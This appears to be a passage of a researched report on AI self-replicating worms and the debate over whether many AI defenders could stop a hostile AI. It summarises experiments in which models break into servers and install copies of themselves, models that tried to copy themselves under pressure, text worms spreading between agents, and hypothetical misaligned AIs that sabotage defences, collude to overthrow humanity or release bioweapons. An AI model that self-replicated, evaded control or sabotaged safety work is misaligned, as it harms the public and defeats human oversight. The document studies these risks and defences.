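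The largest gain from AI may come from helping developers choose better vaccine candidates rather than design them faster. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in three days in January 2020, so faster design could have saved three days at most. If AI helped developers pick a candidate that worked the first time, it could spare them a failed trial and the months spent on it. It could also help them prepare vaccines for whole virus families before an outbreak. But volunteers would still need weeks to become immune, and regulators would still want to watch them for side effects.

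## Laboratory experiments with AI worms and AI defenders

A patch protects a machine against every copy of a worm only if all the copies use the same flaw, as WannaCry's did. Researchers have built worms that use a language model to look for a way into each machine separately, so closing one flaw no longer makes a machine immune.

Suppose each machine has five weaknesses such a worm could use, and owners have fixed each weakness on 90% of machines. If the fixes are independent, only 59% of machines have all five fixes. With ten weaknesses, only 35% have all ten. When R is 3, two-thirds of machines must be immune to stop the spread, so owners who patch well enough to stop a worm with one method could fail against a worm that tries five.

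This flexibility requires a capable language model, which takes up many gigabytes and needs a powerful processor to run at a useful speed. A worm could instead use a model hosted by an AI company, but the company could then close the account, as Anthropic did in the espionage campaign. To avoid this, the worm needs an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. It must break into a machine, install the model, get it working and launch new attacks from there.

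### Tests of separate skills

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested many of the skills a model needs to replicate itself, using a set of 86 tasks called RepliBench. The tasks form 20 groups and cover obtaining computing power and other resources, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies on new machines and keeping them running. In 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The models tested were good at tasks such as dealing with companies that rent out computers, but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep access to them. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who designed the tests, concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

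Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had reported more alarming results, but for an easier task. In their first study, one open-weight model copied itself in five of ten trials and another in nine. The task was mostly to copy a running program to another location, which took about 30 steps. In a later Fudan experiment, a smaller model succeeded in 70% of trials. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), that model already had access to the machine it was copying itself to. The Fudan experiments therefore showed that a model could install itself on a machine it had access to, but did not test whether it could break into one.

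### Breaking in and installing a copy

Air and colleagues, at the non-profit Palisade Research, combined the two steps. They told a model to break into a server through a faulty web application, find the login details, and install a working language model there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered questions.

| Model directing the attack | Released | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
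| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 2026 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

These figures leave out runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82 runs. The Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight Qwen model rather than copying themselves, because their own weights stay on their companies' servers. Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself, and needed only one data-centre processor.

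If a copy succeeds against each target with probability p, R exceeds 1 only if the copy attacks more than 1/p targets before defenders remove it. That means at least two targets at a success rate of 81%, four at 33% and 17 at 6%. Better models therefore leave defenders less time to find each copy, and extra people or AI systems watching for intrusions can help by removing copies before they attack that many targets.

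Palisade also tested whether the copies could continue the attack. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada, then took over machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, without human help after the first instruction. That run succeeded at every step, but in separate tests with a larger Qwen model, only 19% of attempts at the first step succeeded, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, only about one chain in 1,000 would complete all three steps if each had to succeed at the first attempt.

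The targets were also easy. Each server had a single simple flaw and no other defences, and the researchers had arranged for each copy to find its next target under the same name. This kind of worm could install its model only on machines with expensive processors, and such machines are far scarcer than the ordinary computers that Conficker infected.

### A worm in a network of 33 machines

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, studied how an AI worm spreads through a whole network. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that stood in for a company's servers, workstations and internet-connected devices. Every machine had at least one weakness of a kind found in real companies. Some were published software flaws, including the one that WannaCry used, and others were setup mistakes, such as leaving a default password in place. In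 each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm from one machine and let it run by itself for a week.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4 of them. It controlled 70% of the network and was running on 62%. Guan and colleagues say it controlled 73.8% of the network, but that is 23.1 divided by 31.3, which leaves out machines whose weakness the worm never identified. The longest chains of infection were seven generations long.

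The worm did this with an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre processor. It could also use flaws that became public after the model's training had ended. Three further machines had such flaws, published in April and May 2026. With access to published information about the flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Such a worm could start using a flaw soon after it is published, before many owners have installed the patch.

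Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and most of the failures came from errors in the code that the model wrote. After a failure, other copies of the worm tried the same target. If their attempts had been independent, four would have given a 90% chance of success. But the worm failed to take over about ten machines during the whole week, even though it kept returning to difficult ones. All the copies used the same model, so they probably shared its weaknesses.

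Defenders could not have stopped this worm by switching off one central machine. Copies could keep running after others were removed, and could reinfect cleaned machines. But they depended on processors powerful enough to run the model. Copies on ordinary machines sent their queries to copies on better-equipped ones, and switched to another if one failed. Only five of the 33 machines were classed as having such a processor. Disconnecting all five, along with the attacker's own, would presumably have left the remaining copies unable to plan new attacks. A future worm might avoid this limit by using stolen accounts with AI companies, until the companies closed them.

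To run several networks at once in the main experiment, the researchers let all copies of the worm use a shared pool of processors, so the worm did not have to set up its own model on the machines it captured. They tested that ability separately, and the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. They warn that the worm might have spread more slowly without the shared pool.

Even with it, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of questions to the model. The number of infected machines grew roughly in a straight line at first instead of doubling at regular intervals, possibly because the copies soon ran short of easy targets in such a small network. The experiment therefore does not give a reliable doubling time or R for a larger network.

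It also cannot show how well defenders would do, because the machines had no antivirus software or active firewall, no staff were watching, and every machine could reach every other. In a network where only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, each copy would have to examine about ten times as many machines to find the same number of victims. The worm would also have been fairly easy to notice, since the researchers had deliberately not taught it to hide. It reused stolen passwords on many machines and made regular connections that monitoring software could look for.

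The worm changed its own code several times after a failed attempt. The researchers therefore relied on barriers outside the machines the worm could control. A kill switch, or a built-in stop like the one that ended Code Red's first outbreak, might not survive in every copy of a worm that rewrites itself.

### Small models on household devices

An AI worm could infect many more machines if it could run on cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested parts of this idea at Anthropic. They asked a nine-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, to get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine hardware types. An ordinary worm's author would have to prepare for each type in advance.

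They also bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for a model with 26 billion parameters, so they split it across all 15. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Planning one attack might take 200 questions, each with a 500-token answer. At this speed, writing the answers alone would take three days, which helps explain why Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to have a doubling time of days.

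The third experiment tested whether a worm could spread across eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Starting on one of them, the worm had to find the others, copy itself and set up a working model on each. Only one open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed all the steps. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). GLM-5.2 is too large for the devices it was attacking, so it ran on a separate server. Defenders could have stopped the spread by disconnecting that server.

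Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. However, the copies might improve with experience. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on the whole task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

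Even a large number of slow devices would provide only modest computing power. Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of television boxes and cheap routers, had more than two million devices at its peak. If each copy of the model ran on 15 devices, the botnet could run about 133,000 copies. According to 华尔街见闻, their combined output would equal that of about 40 high-end data-centre processors. But the botnet would be harder to shut down, because a data centre's owner can turn off 40 processors in minutes and nobody could quickly reach two million devices in people's homes.

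### Are the warnings premature?

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, said Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what the headline claimed. He objected that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, that they had told the programs to spread, and that the target machines had an entry point that required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. The business professor Ethan Mollick took a milder view and called the post a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough.

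Zhou and Freeman acknowledged that their spreading result was an upper bound because the entry point was open. They also wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", which Saxton quotes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026). Saxton put an even smaller model on the computer that controls his house lights and gave it a list of three devices it could use. It switched on a garage light that was not on the list. This is only one informal test, but it shows how far a model that fits on cheap hardware can be from running a long attack without mistakes.

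Kurtzer's point about the open entry point does not apply to the experiments by Palisade and by Guan and colleagues, because the models had to break in. His point about instructions does apply, because the researchers told those models to spread too. That instruction is realistic for criminal attacks, because a criminal would also tell a worm to spread. For an AI system that escapes on its own, the experiments show only that it might be able to copy itself, not whether it would try. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the tested models attempted to copy themselves when given access to a group of computers and put under pressure to keep a service running. That suggests an instruction may not always be necessary, although the researchers had created the pressure.

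AI companies have recently given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once listed it as a reason to apply stricter safeguards, but had removed it from that list by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that cannot by itself delay a model's release. Yet the models have improved quickly on Palisade's test, a trajectory that Casanova-Mazet called the new part of the results in comments for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. According to the article's headline, experts think it is too soon to panic. Both judgements seem reasonable, since success rates have risen steeply but every test so far has used targets that nobody was defending.

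### Finding flaws and installing repairs

Defenders can also use AI to look for weaknesses. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not known about, and produced patches for 11. On average, a task cost about $152 and the systems took about 45 minutes to submit a patch.

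The patch is ready after those 45 minutes, but the software's maintainers still have to check and publish it, and owners have to install it. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe. It repaired most of the 22 in Firefox 148, which many users received through automatic updates. This is close to the best case, because one organisation maintains the program and can send a new version to nearly everyone who uses it.

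Repair can fall far behind discovery. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD had cost less than $20,000 in total. But more than 99% of the flaws still had no patch, partly because people had to check the reports and maintainers had to deal with them. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations first so that they could begin repairs before attackers had anything similar.

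Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong with the old version. Anthropic attributes much of the real harm from cyberattacks to flaws that are public but patched on only some devices. Guan and colleagues built a worm that used new flaws after reading about them, which shows how AI could make this worse. If AI helps defenders publish ten times as many patches but owners don't install them any faster, attackers will have more published flaws to choose from.

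Some AI worms spread as text between AI agents. An agent reads a malicious message, saves it in a file that it will read again later, and passes it on. In tests described in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, by Zha and Wang (2026), such a message spread across three different agent programs without anyone clicking on anything. Zha and Wang propose a defence that tracks text from untrusted sources, stops agents from saving it and later reading it back as an instruction, and limits what agents may do after reading it. In their experiments, this blocked every attack they had demonstrated. The makers of the agent programs could build the defence in for all their users, so a few developers could protect a great many machines.

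Defenders have also used AI during a real attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions, which the company detected and analysed largely with AI. The company first tried to analyse them with leading commercial models, but this did not work. Boudier recommends that security teams set up their own open-weight model in advance. Hugging Face benefits when people use such models, but the incident still shows that defenders with access to powerful AI may be unable to use it when an attack begins.

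### Could AI make repair a growing defence?

The defence provided by the systems in DARPA's competition does not grow by itself, because a machine that installs a patch does not help to repair any others. But it is cheap and easy to enlarge. At $152 per task, a million dollars pays for about 6,600 tasks. The cost of finding a flaw also does not rise with the number of machines, since one discovery can protect everyone who runs the same program.

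A central patch also doesn't fix mistakes that owners made when setting up their machines. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, the worm exploited these general types of weakness about as often as published software flaws (55% and 52%). They suggest adapting the worm's abilities to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker arrives. If organisations each ran such a system on their own networks, total repair capacity would rise with the number taking part. That would help greatly with local mistakes, which somebody has to find one network at a time. However, capacity would not grow during an outbreak unless more organisations joined.

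In a growing defence, the AI on each repaired machine would repair others. Such a system might work well against a slow worm. Suppose two million machines are vulnerable and a worm that doubles every three days has reached 10,000 of them. A hundred machines then start passing on a repair that doubles every day. By Shakkottai and Srikant's formula, infections would peak at about 130,000 after roughly two weeks. Without the repair, the worm would eventually infect nearly all two million.

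It is hard to decide which repairs a machine should accept. The fingerprint check in Shakkottai and Srikant's design works only if every machine gets the same patch, and an AI system might write a different repair for each one. The receiving machine would have to trust the AI that wrote the repair or test the repair first, because an attacker could send malicious code disguised as a repair. Owners would also have to agree to the repairs beforehand, or the result could be another Welchia, a worm that patched machines without permission. So far, AI has mainly made fixed defences much larger, rather than helping defences spread from machine to machine.

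### What defenders could do in a few days

A worm that took days to double would give people far more time to respond than Slammer did. The table shows how much a worm that doubles every three days, used here as an example, would grow while defenders carried out a task.

| Task | Time taken | Growth of the worm meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| AI system submits a patch, DARPA final | 45 minutes | Under 1% |
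| npm begins removing ChainDrop | About 1 hour | 1% |
| 44% of English GP practices patch after WannaCry | About 2 days | 60% |
| Most machines hit by Code Red get the patch | Up to 4 weeks | About 650 times |
| Organised blocking of Conficker begins | 12 weeks | Limited only by the number of vulnerable machines |

Getting owners to install a patch in one week instead of four would prevent seven of this worm's doublings, while speeding up the 45-minute step would make almost no difference. Central measures such as removing a package or filtering traffic would also have time to work before the worm did most of its damage.

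Defenders can start responding only when somebody notices the worm. Starting from one machine and doubling every three days, it would take 40 days to reach 10,000 machines. If defenders discovered it then, they would have 20 days before it reached a million, compared with 40 days if they discovered it at 100 machines. A company that monitors its network might well notice the repeated login attempts, but hardly anyone monitors a television box.

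Cheap devices are also the hardest to fix. Many off-brand TV boxes get no security updates, so a patch written in 45 minutes might never reach them. Internet providers could block the worm's traffic, though this would be harder if the worm could change how it communicated. Owners could unplug the boxes, but they would first have to learn that the boxes were infected.

The doubling time could also fall. The chain in Palisade's experiment took less than an hour per machine because it ran on data-centre processors and had easy targets. A worm that doubled that quickly would grow from one machine to a million in about 18 hours. Guan and colleagues expect faster processors and more efficient models to speed up worms like theirs, so they consider fast, automated patching increasingly urgent.

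## The argument that many AI defenders would defeat one attacker

If attacks become too fast for people to follow, defenders will have to rely on AI systems of their own. Some researchers think this could work even against a hostile AI far more capable than any person, provided equally capable defending systems outnumber it. Nobody can test this, or time it as researchers timed Code Red, so the debate consists of analogies, thought experiments and guessed ratios, often from people who say they are arguing outside their field.

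### Technologies that may favour attack

Bostrom makes the general case for pessimism in the 2019 paper that contains the thought experiment about home-made nuclear bombs. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

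The danger depends on three features of today's world. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

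Two of his examples require the same effort, a year's work by five moderately skilled people. In one, they make a bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, and he thinks the great majority of cities might escape destruction. In the other, they make a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, and he expects civilisation to end within a few years. Each bomb can be used only once, so hundreds of groups would have to succeed to devastate the world, whereas one group with the pathogen would be enough.

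Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would carry out such an attack and that no punishment would deter them. He estimates that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows even roughly how many willing attackers it would take to cause a disaster with a new technology. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of the 13 doublings between one and about 8,000, halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster in only one case in 13.

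Defence may also fail to catch up because protection can be much harder to develop than the means of destruction. Bostrom allows that protection against some technologies, perhaps including nuclear weapons, may never be possible. Governments might also have only hours or days to respond if a laboratory publishes a result and a blogger explains how anybody could use it for mass destruction.

He therefore focuses on stopping attackers before they act. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers check what it flags. He estimates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could protect a dictatorship from rebellion, and does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh that risk. A milder proposal is to speed up the development of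 protective technologies and slow down that of dangerous ones, so that the protective ones are ready first.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson responded to an earlier version of the paper. He had yet to see data supporting a common warning in the technology industry that small groups could do more and more damage with germs, bombs and computers. He quotes Kevin Kelly, who wrote in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. It rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar, nuclear weapons were only about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

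Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme but unlikely scenarios. Some of these scenarios suggest that the world needs stronger government, while others suggest that stronger government would itself be the disaster, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other.

The lack of a trend is a good reason to doubt that individuals are already becoming steadily more lethal. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, because one invention could change the situation suddenly. Cost per victim is also a poor guide to self-propagating attacks, because the attacker does not pay for the later victims. Morris, for example, infected a tenth of the early internet without a support team.

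### Barak's case for relative power

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects Bostrom's hypothesis in his Windows on Theory essay of January 2025. He argues that humanity can survive an *unaligned superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than people that does not keep to the rules people have set for it. He compares such a system to North Korea. The country might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its current arsenal of more than 50 nuclear bombs, but today it is poor and isolated, and stronger states keep it in check.

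Barak turns this into a rough calculation about *compute*, the processing power that AI systems run on. Attackers and defenders will each have some of it, and the rest will go to ordinary business. Better AI makes each unit more powerful on both sides, though perhaps not equally. The important figure is the *offence-defence ratio*, the number of units of defensive effort needed to cancel one unit of attacking effort. If the ratio is 5 and attackers have 1% of the world's compute, defenders need 5%. If the ratio is 100, defenders would lose even with the other 99%.

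Barak expects a manageable ratio, partly because very large attacks may need disproportionate effort. He writes that killing 1,000 people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many smaller ones. He also thinks that in past surprise attacks such as Pearl Harbor and 11 September 2001, more intelligence would often have helped the defenders more than the attackers. If reliable systems greatly outnumber hostile ones, he expects the reliable ones to discover any dangerous technology first, leaving time to prepare. He does not claim that safety is guaranteed or that a hostile system could not do massive harm.

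The point about large attacks fits bombs better than diseases. Bombing twice as many people takes more explosives or more bombers, but any extra effort in a self-propagating attack goes into the design before release. Discovering a danger first is also not enough to protect people from it, as the 11-month wait for a COVID-19 vaccine showed.

### Mirror bacteria

Ryan Greenblatt challenged Barak's argument in a reply beneath the essay, giving the clearest public example he knew of a biological threat that might end humanity.

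Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins use only one form. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, it should in theory behave just like the natural version, because its parts would still fit one another. But the immune systems of people, animals and plants might be less able to detect it.

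In December 2024, scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause unstoppable infections and irreversible damage to nature, and published a long technical report alongside the warning. *The Inverted Bacteria That Experts Think Might Kill Everyone*, a newsletter article from May 2026, counts 38 authors on the technical report, including two Nobel laureates, and describes sceptics as hard to find. Researchers have made mirror versions of some parts of a bacterium, but not a whole one.

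Even *Moderately Skeptical of Risks of Mirror Biology* accepts that most pioneers of the relevant methods are deeply concerned. It sets aside deliberate attacks, arguing that bioengineering will make dangerous organisms possible with or without mirror molecules. The technical report discusses two other doubts: whether mirror bacteria could find enough usable nutrients, and whether natural predators would keep them in check.

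The risk is worth taking seriously because the people worried about it are well regarded, especially since some of them would have to give up their own research plans. But no mirror bacterium exists to test, so its behaviour in soil, plants or people remains a prediction. If the prediction is right, tracing and isolating patients would do little, because people could keep catching the infection from their surroundings.

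### Fifty attackers and 5,000 defenders

Greenblatt thinks about 50 biology experts who wanted to cause maximum damage could in principle create mirror bacteria if nobody stopped them. He expects releasing the bacteria would most likely kill the majority of humanity. Another commenter thinks the task is too hard and that people would eventually find a way to counter the bacteria. Greenblatt replied that he had in mind perhaps ten years and substantial funding, or less time with the help of advanced AI.

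Barak, who says he is no expert in biology, replied that he thinks "we have a good shot" if 50 experts are trying to cause as much damage as possible and 5,000 are trying to foresee and prepare for it, a ratio of 100 defenders to each attacker. Greenblatt thinks the ratio could be well over 100, because he considers it plausible that more than 5,000 experts would be needed just to keep deaths from a well-designed mirror weapon below 30%. He says manufacturers could make mirror antibiotics for people, but these would not save most large plants, and nobody has a clear plan for a full defence.

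They also disagree about how much harder it gets to kill the last survivors. Barak guesses that killing 99% of people is at least ten times as hard as killing 90%, while Greenblatt guesses about twice as hard. If the same factor applied each time the number of survivors fell to a tenth, leaving a single survivor would take nearly a billion times the effort of killing 90% on Barak's figure, but only about 500 times on Greenblatt's. Neither claims that the factor stays constant, and Greenblatt expects that it does not.

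Greenblatt thinks the last survivors may not matter much for who ends up in control. If a hostile AI started with 0.1% of the world's resources and destroyed 99.95% of everyone else's, it would have twice as much as all its opponents combined. He adds that few people would take comfort in defeating an AI that had killed 90% of humanity, and Barak agrees. Barak's argument that an attack gets harder as it proceeds is therefore a better reason to doubt extinction than to doubt a loss of control or billions of deaths.

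Despite this example, Greenblatt thinks that people could win a war against a hostile AI, even one substantially more capable than humans, and that defence may not be at much of a disadvantage once technology reaches its limits. But he thinks this might require very costly measures, such as having everyone live in sealed, laboratory-grade buildings.

### What the numbers assume

The two sides give similar figures for different tasks.

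| | Barak | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Experts foresee the attack and prepare | Not specified |
| Countermeasures | Experts develop them; governments can also order people to stay at home and hand out gas masks | Mirror antibiotics for people; no clear plan for a full defence |
| Losses accepted | Not specified | Up to 30% of people |
| Defenders needed per attacker | 100 for "a good shot" | Plausibly well over 100 |

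Greenblatt's limit of 30% is twice the death toll that Bostrom counts as the devastation of civilisation. A stricter limit would presumably require still more defenders.

Barak's figure counts people working before an attack is launched. If 50 attackers need ten years to prepare, they put in 500 years of work. If 5,000 defenders work for the same ten years, they put in 50,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. If the defenders learn of the danger only in the last year, the ratio falls to 10 to 1. If they start after the launch, they have no preparation to draw on. Against a disease that doubles every three days, a fixed defence with 100 times as many people gains only 20 days.

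Defenders may also have to divide their effort. Suppose 100 different attacks are possible and each needs its own countermeasure. If 5,000 experts spread themselves evenly, 50 work on each countermeasure, which is no more than the attackers have working on the one attack they choose. Lanchester's divided armies have the same weakness. Equipment that works against many attacks, such as air filters, avoids much of this problem because the defenders don't have to guess which attack will come.

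A few people able to stop an attack before release could achieve more than thousands of experts working afterward. Greenblatt himself thinks US intelligence agencies might fairly easily stop an attempt to make mirror bacteria, at least if they tried. The bacteria would then never be released, so the ratio of defenders to attackers after release would not matter.

Another commenter on Barak's essay argues that even good odds against each threat may not be enough. The commenter expects superintelligent systems to make about 100 years of technological progress in five, including many lethal inventions. If defenders had a 98% chance of coping with each of 20 such inventions, and the chances were independent, they would have only a 67% chance of coping with all of them. Their chance would be higher if one defence works against several inventions or if nobody uses some of them.

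Barak thought this commenter was claiming that the offence-defence ratio is infinite. The commenter denied this and gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. Deflecting it would have taken a finite amount of effort, but far more than humanity could have managed at the time. A finite ratio is reassuring only if defenders can make the necessary effort in time.

Barak cites COVID-19 as evidence about emergency measures, since governments quickly imposed restrictions that had seemed unthinkable. A reader of the Windows on Theory essay objected that these measures worked only because the disease was not deadlier, that fighting the pandemic cost far more than creating one would, and that the restrictions used up political support that governments may need next time. The first objection is doubtful, since people might be more willing to stay at home during a deadlier outbreak. It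 is stronger if it refers to the workers who kept supplying food and power in 2020, because they might refuse to come in. Greenblatt also thinks stay-at-home orders would not help much against mirror bacteria and might do harm.

### Buterin's case for defences everywhere

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues for many general defences, so that no single system has to protect everyone. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed, and then activates them. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

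Buterin objects that the scenario gives only one side the benefits of AI. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. He estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission to a quarter, and that telling people immediately when they are infected could cut the remainder to a third. Strengthening the immune system in the airways might then cut what is left by a third. Together these measures would lower R by a factor of 18, enough to bring an R of 15 down to about 0.8.

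That figure leaves little margin, and the factors are guesses. If a tenth of transmission happened at such close range that better air had no effect on it, R would fall only to about 1.1. The disease would still spread, but its slower growth would give people more time.

Buterin does not expect an easy victory for humanity. He says his biological arguments do not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, and that a war with AI-designed diseases would be extremely dangerous. He thinks an AI that already held a powerful position might not attack if it risked even partial failure. His defences work only if the hostile AI does not control all local security forces, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

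He is optimistic about defending against hacking in the long run, because he expects developers to use AI to remove dangerous flaws before they release software. He supports this with a graph of falling error rates based on a survey by an AI research tool, which is thin evidence for such a large claim. Against persuasion, he proposes giving people AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Such a system could help its owner recognize manipulation by a slightly stronger one.

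Kokotajlo concedes that a real attack would probably be messier than the strike in his scenario, and that there would be more room for defences if superhuman AI took longer to arrive. But he doubts that protection can replace catching attackers. Societies deal with murder by pursuing murderers, since giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He also thinks that power would already be too concentrated by the time the defences were needed. To win, France would need a power grid that could withstand hacking and would also have to defeat armies of robots built in the United States and China.

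Part of the disagreement is about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo fears that defenders with AI six months behind the hostile system would lose, because the stronger system could find an attack they had not thought of or sabotage their countermeasures. Tom Davidson replied that six months seems manageable, since building large-scale physical infrastructure such as factories would take years. Both could be right about different attacks, because a six-month lead might be decisive for breaking into computers but matter much less for an attack that needs large numbers of new robots.

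Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, questioned whether anyone would build the defences in time. He asked why there was no AI that could talk people out of delusions brought on by chatbots, and why nobody had built one beforehand. His example counts against assuming that defenders will automatically use whatever AI makes available, though it does not show that such a defence is impossible.

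In the scenario, the AIs that would design and build the defences are allied with the attacker. Abram Demski pointed out that they could fail to produce an important defence, or produce a poor version of it. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list the 50 most promising defences. If the experts found a great idea that the AI had left out, the company could treat the omission as a warning. Kokotajlo thought the AI could still do plenty of conspicuous safety work while avoiding any work that would stop it, and that suspicious employees would struggle to convince their colleagues.

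Some defences are easier to check than others. A building owner can measure how many particles a filter removes, no matter who designed it, while flaws that a more capable AI has hidden in software may be very hard to find. This favours simple equipment that people install early, which Esvelt recommends for other reasons.

### Defenders who obey the law

Even reliable defenders may be unable to use all their power. A hostile AI could copy itself onto any server it broke into, pay people with stolen money and blackmail others. But a company that uses AI to protect its customers can't lawfully enter someone else's computer to remove a worm. Police have wider powers, but usually only within their own country, and armed forces that act abroad risk starting a war. If an AI gained influence legally, the authorities might have no grounds to intervene.

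The law also helps defenders, who can raise money openly, ask the public for help and get cooperation from companies and courts. In March 2026, for example, US authorities could seize the servers behind four botnets. Legal limits also prevent some harm like that caused by Welchia's uninvited repairs, and removing those limits would create new dangers.

The delay in getting legal permission is probably the greater handicap, and adding AI defenders would not shorten it. If officials need six days to get a court order, a worm that doubles every three days grows fourfold in the meantime, and one that doubles every hour has probably run out of machines to infect. Governments could reduce the delay by deciding in advance when an internet provider may block a worm's traffic or disconnect a customer.

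### Defenders who fail together

Barak's argument depends on most of the world's AI capability being on the defenders' side. Some think good AIs could control bad ones because people have kept dangerous individuals more or less under control for thousands of years. But people mostly turn to crime for their own reasons and at different times, whereas a company may run a million copies of one model, and a flaw in its training could affect them all.

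Suppose there are 100 equally powerful AI systems, and each has a 10% chance of being hostile. If the chances are independent, about ten will be hostile, and they will almost certainly not outnumber the rest. If all 100 share the same training and therefore turn out the same way, there is a 10% chance that all of them are hostile and the defenders have no reliable system. The average number of hostile systems is ten in both cases.

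Using models from several companies helps if the models really differ. One commenter on Barak's essay expects AI systems' values to vary a good deal between companies. Demski is less hopeful because even thousands of companies might train their models with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden adds that if several superintelligences are misaligned and none is reliable, they will probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains.

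Davidson asks why a misaligned AI would not instead make a deal with people and report the other misaligned AIs. Finnveden supports offering such deals, but thinks it less than 50% likely that people would credibly promise AIs a large share of future resources, even if this would prevent a takeover. Thane Ruthenis doubts that such a deal could work, because people could not enforce it against a superintelligence.

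Competition could make reliable AI systems more or less common. Barak expects customers to demand them, because an AI that does not follow instructions is less useful. Others answered that an AI hiding hostile aims could seem just as useful until it was too late. Kokotajlo expects that making systems reliable would put a company more than three months behind less careful rivals, who would then have the most capable systems.

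Defenders would therefore need a way to test their AI systems before relying on them. Eli Lifland, another *AI 2027* author, thinks being able to evaluate alignment is more important than being able to build an aligned human-level AI. He thinks an AI only somewhat more capable than people might struggle to stop them from discovering such a test. For now, estimates of how often separately trained AI defenders would fail together are opinions, and neither discussion includes measurements.
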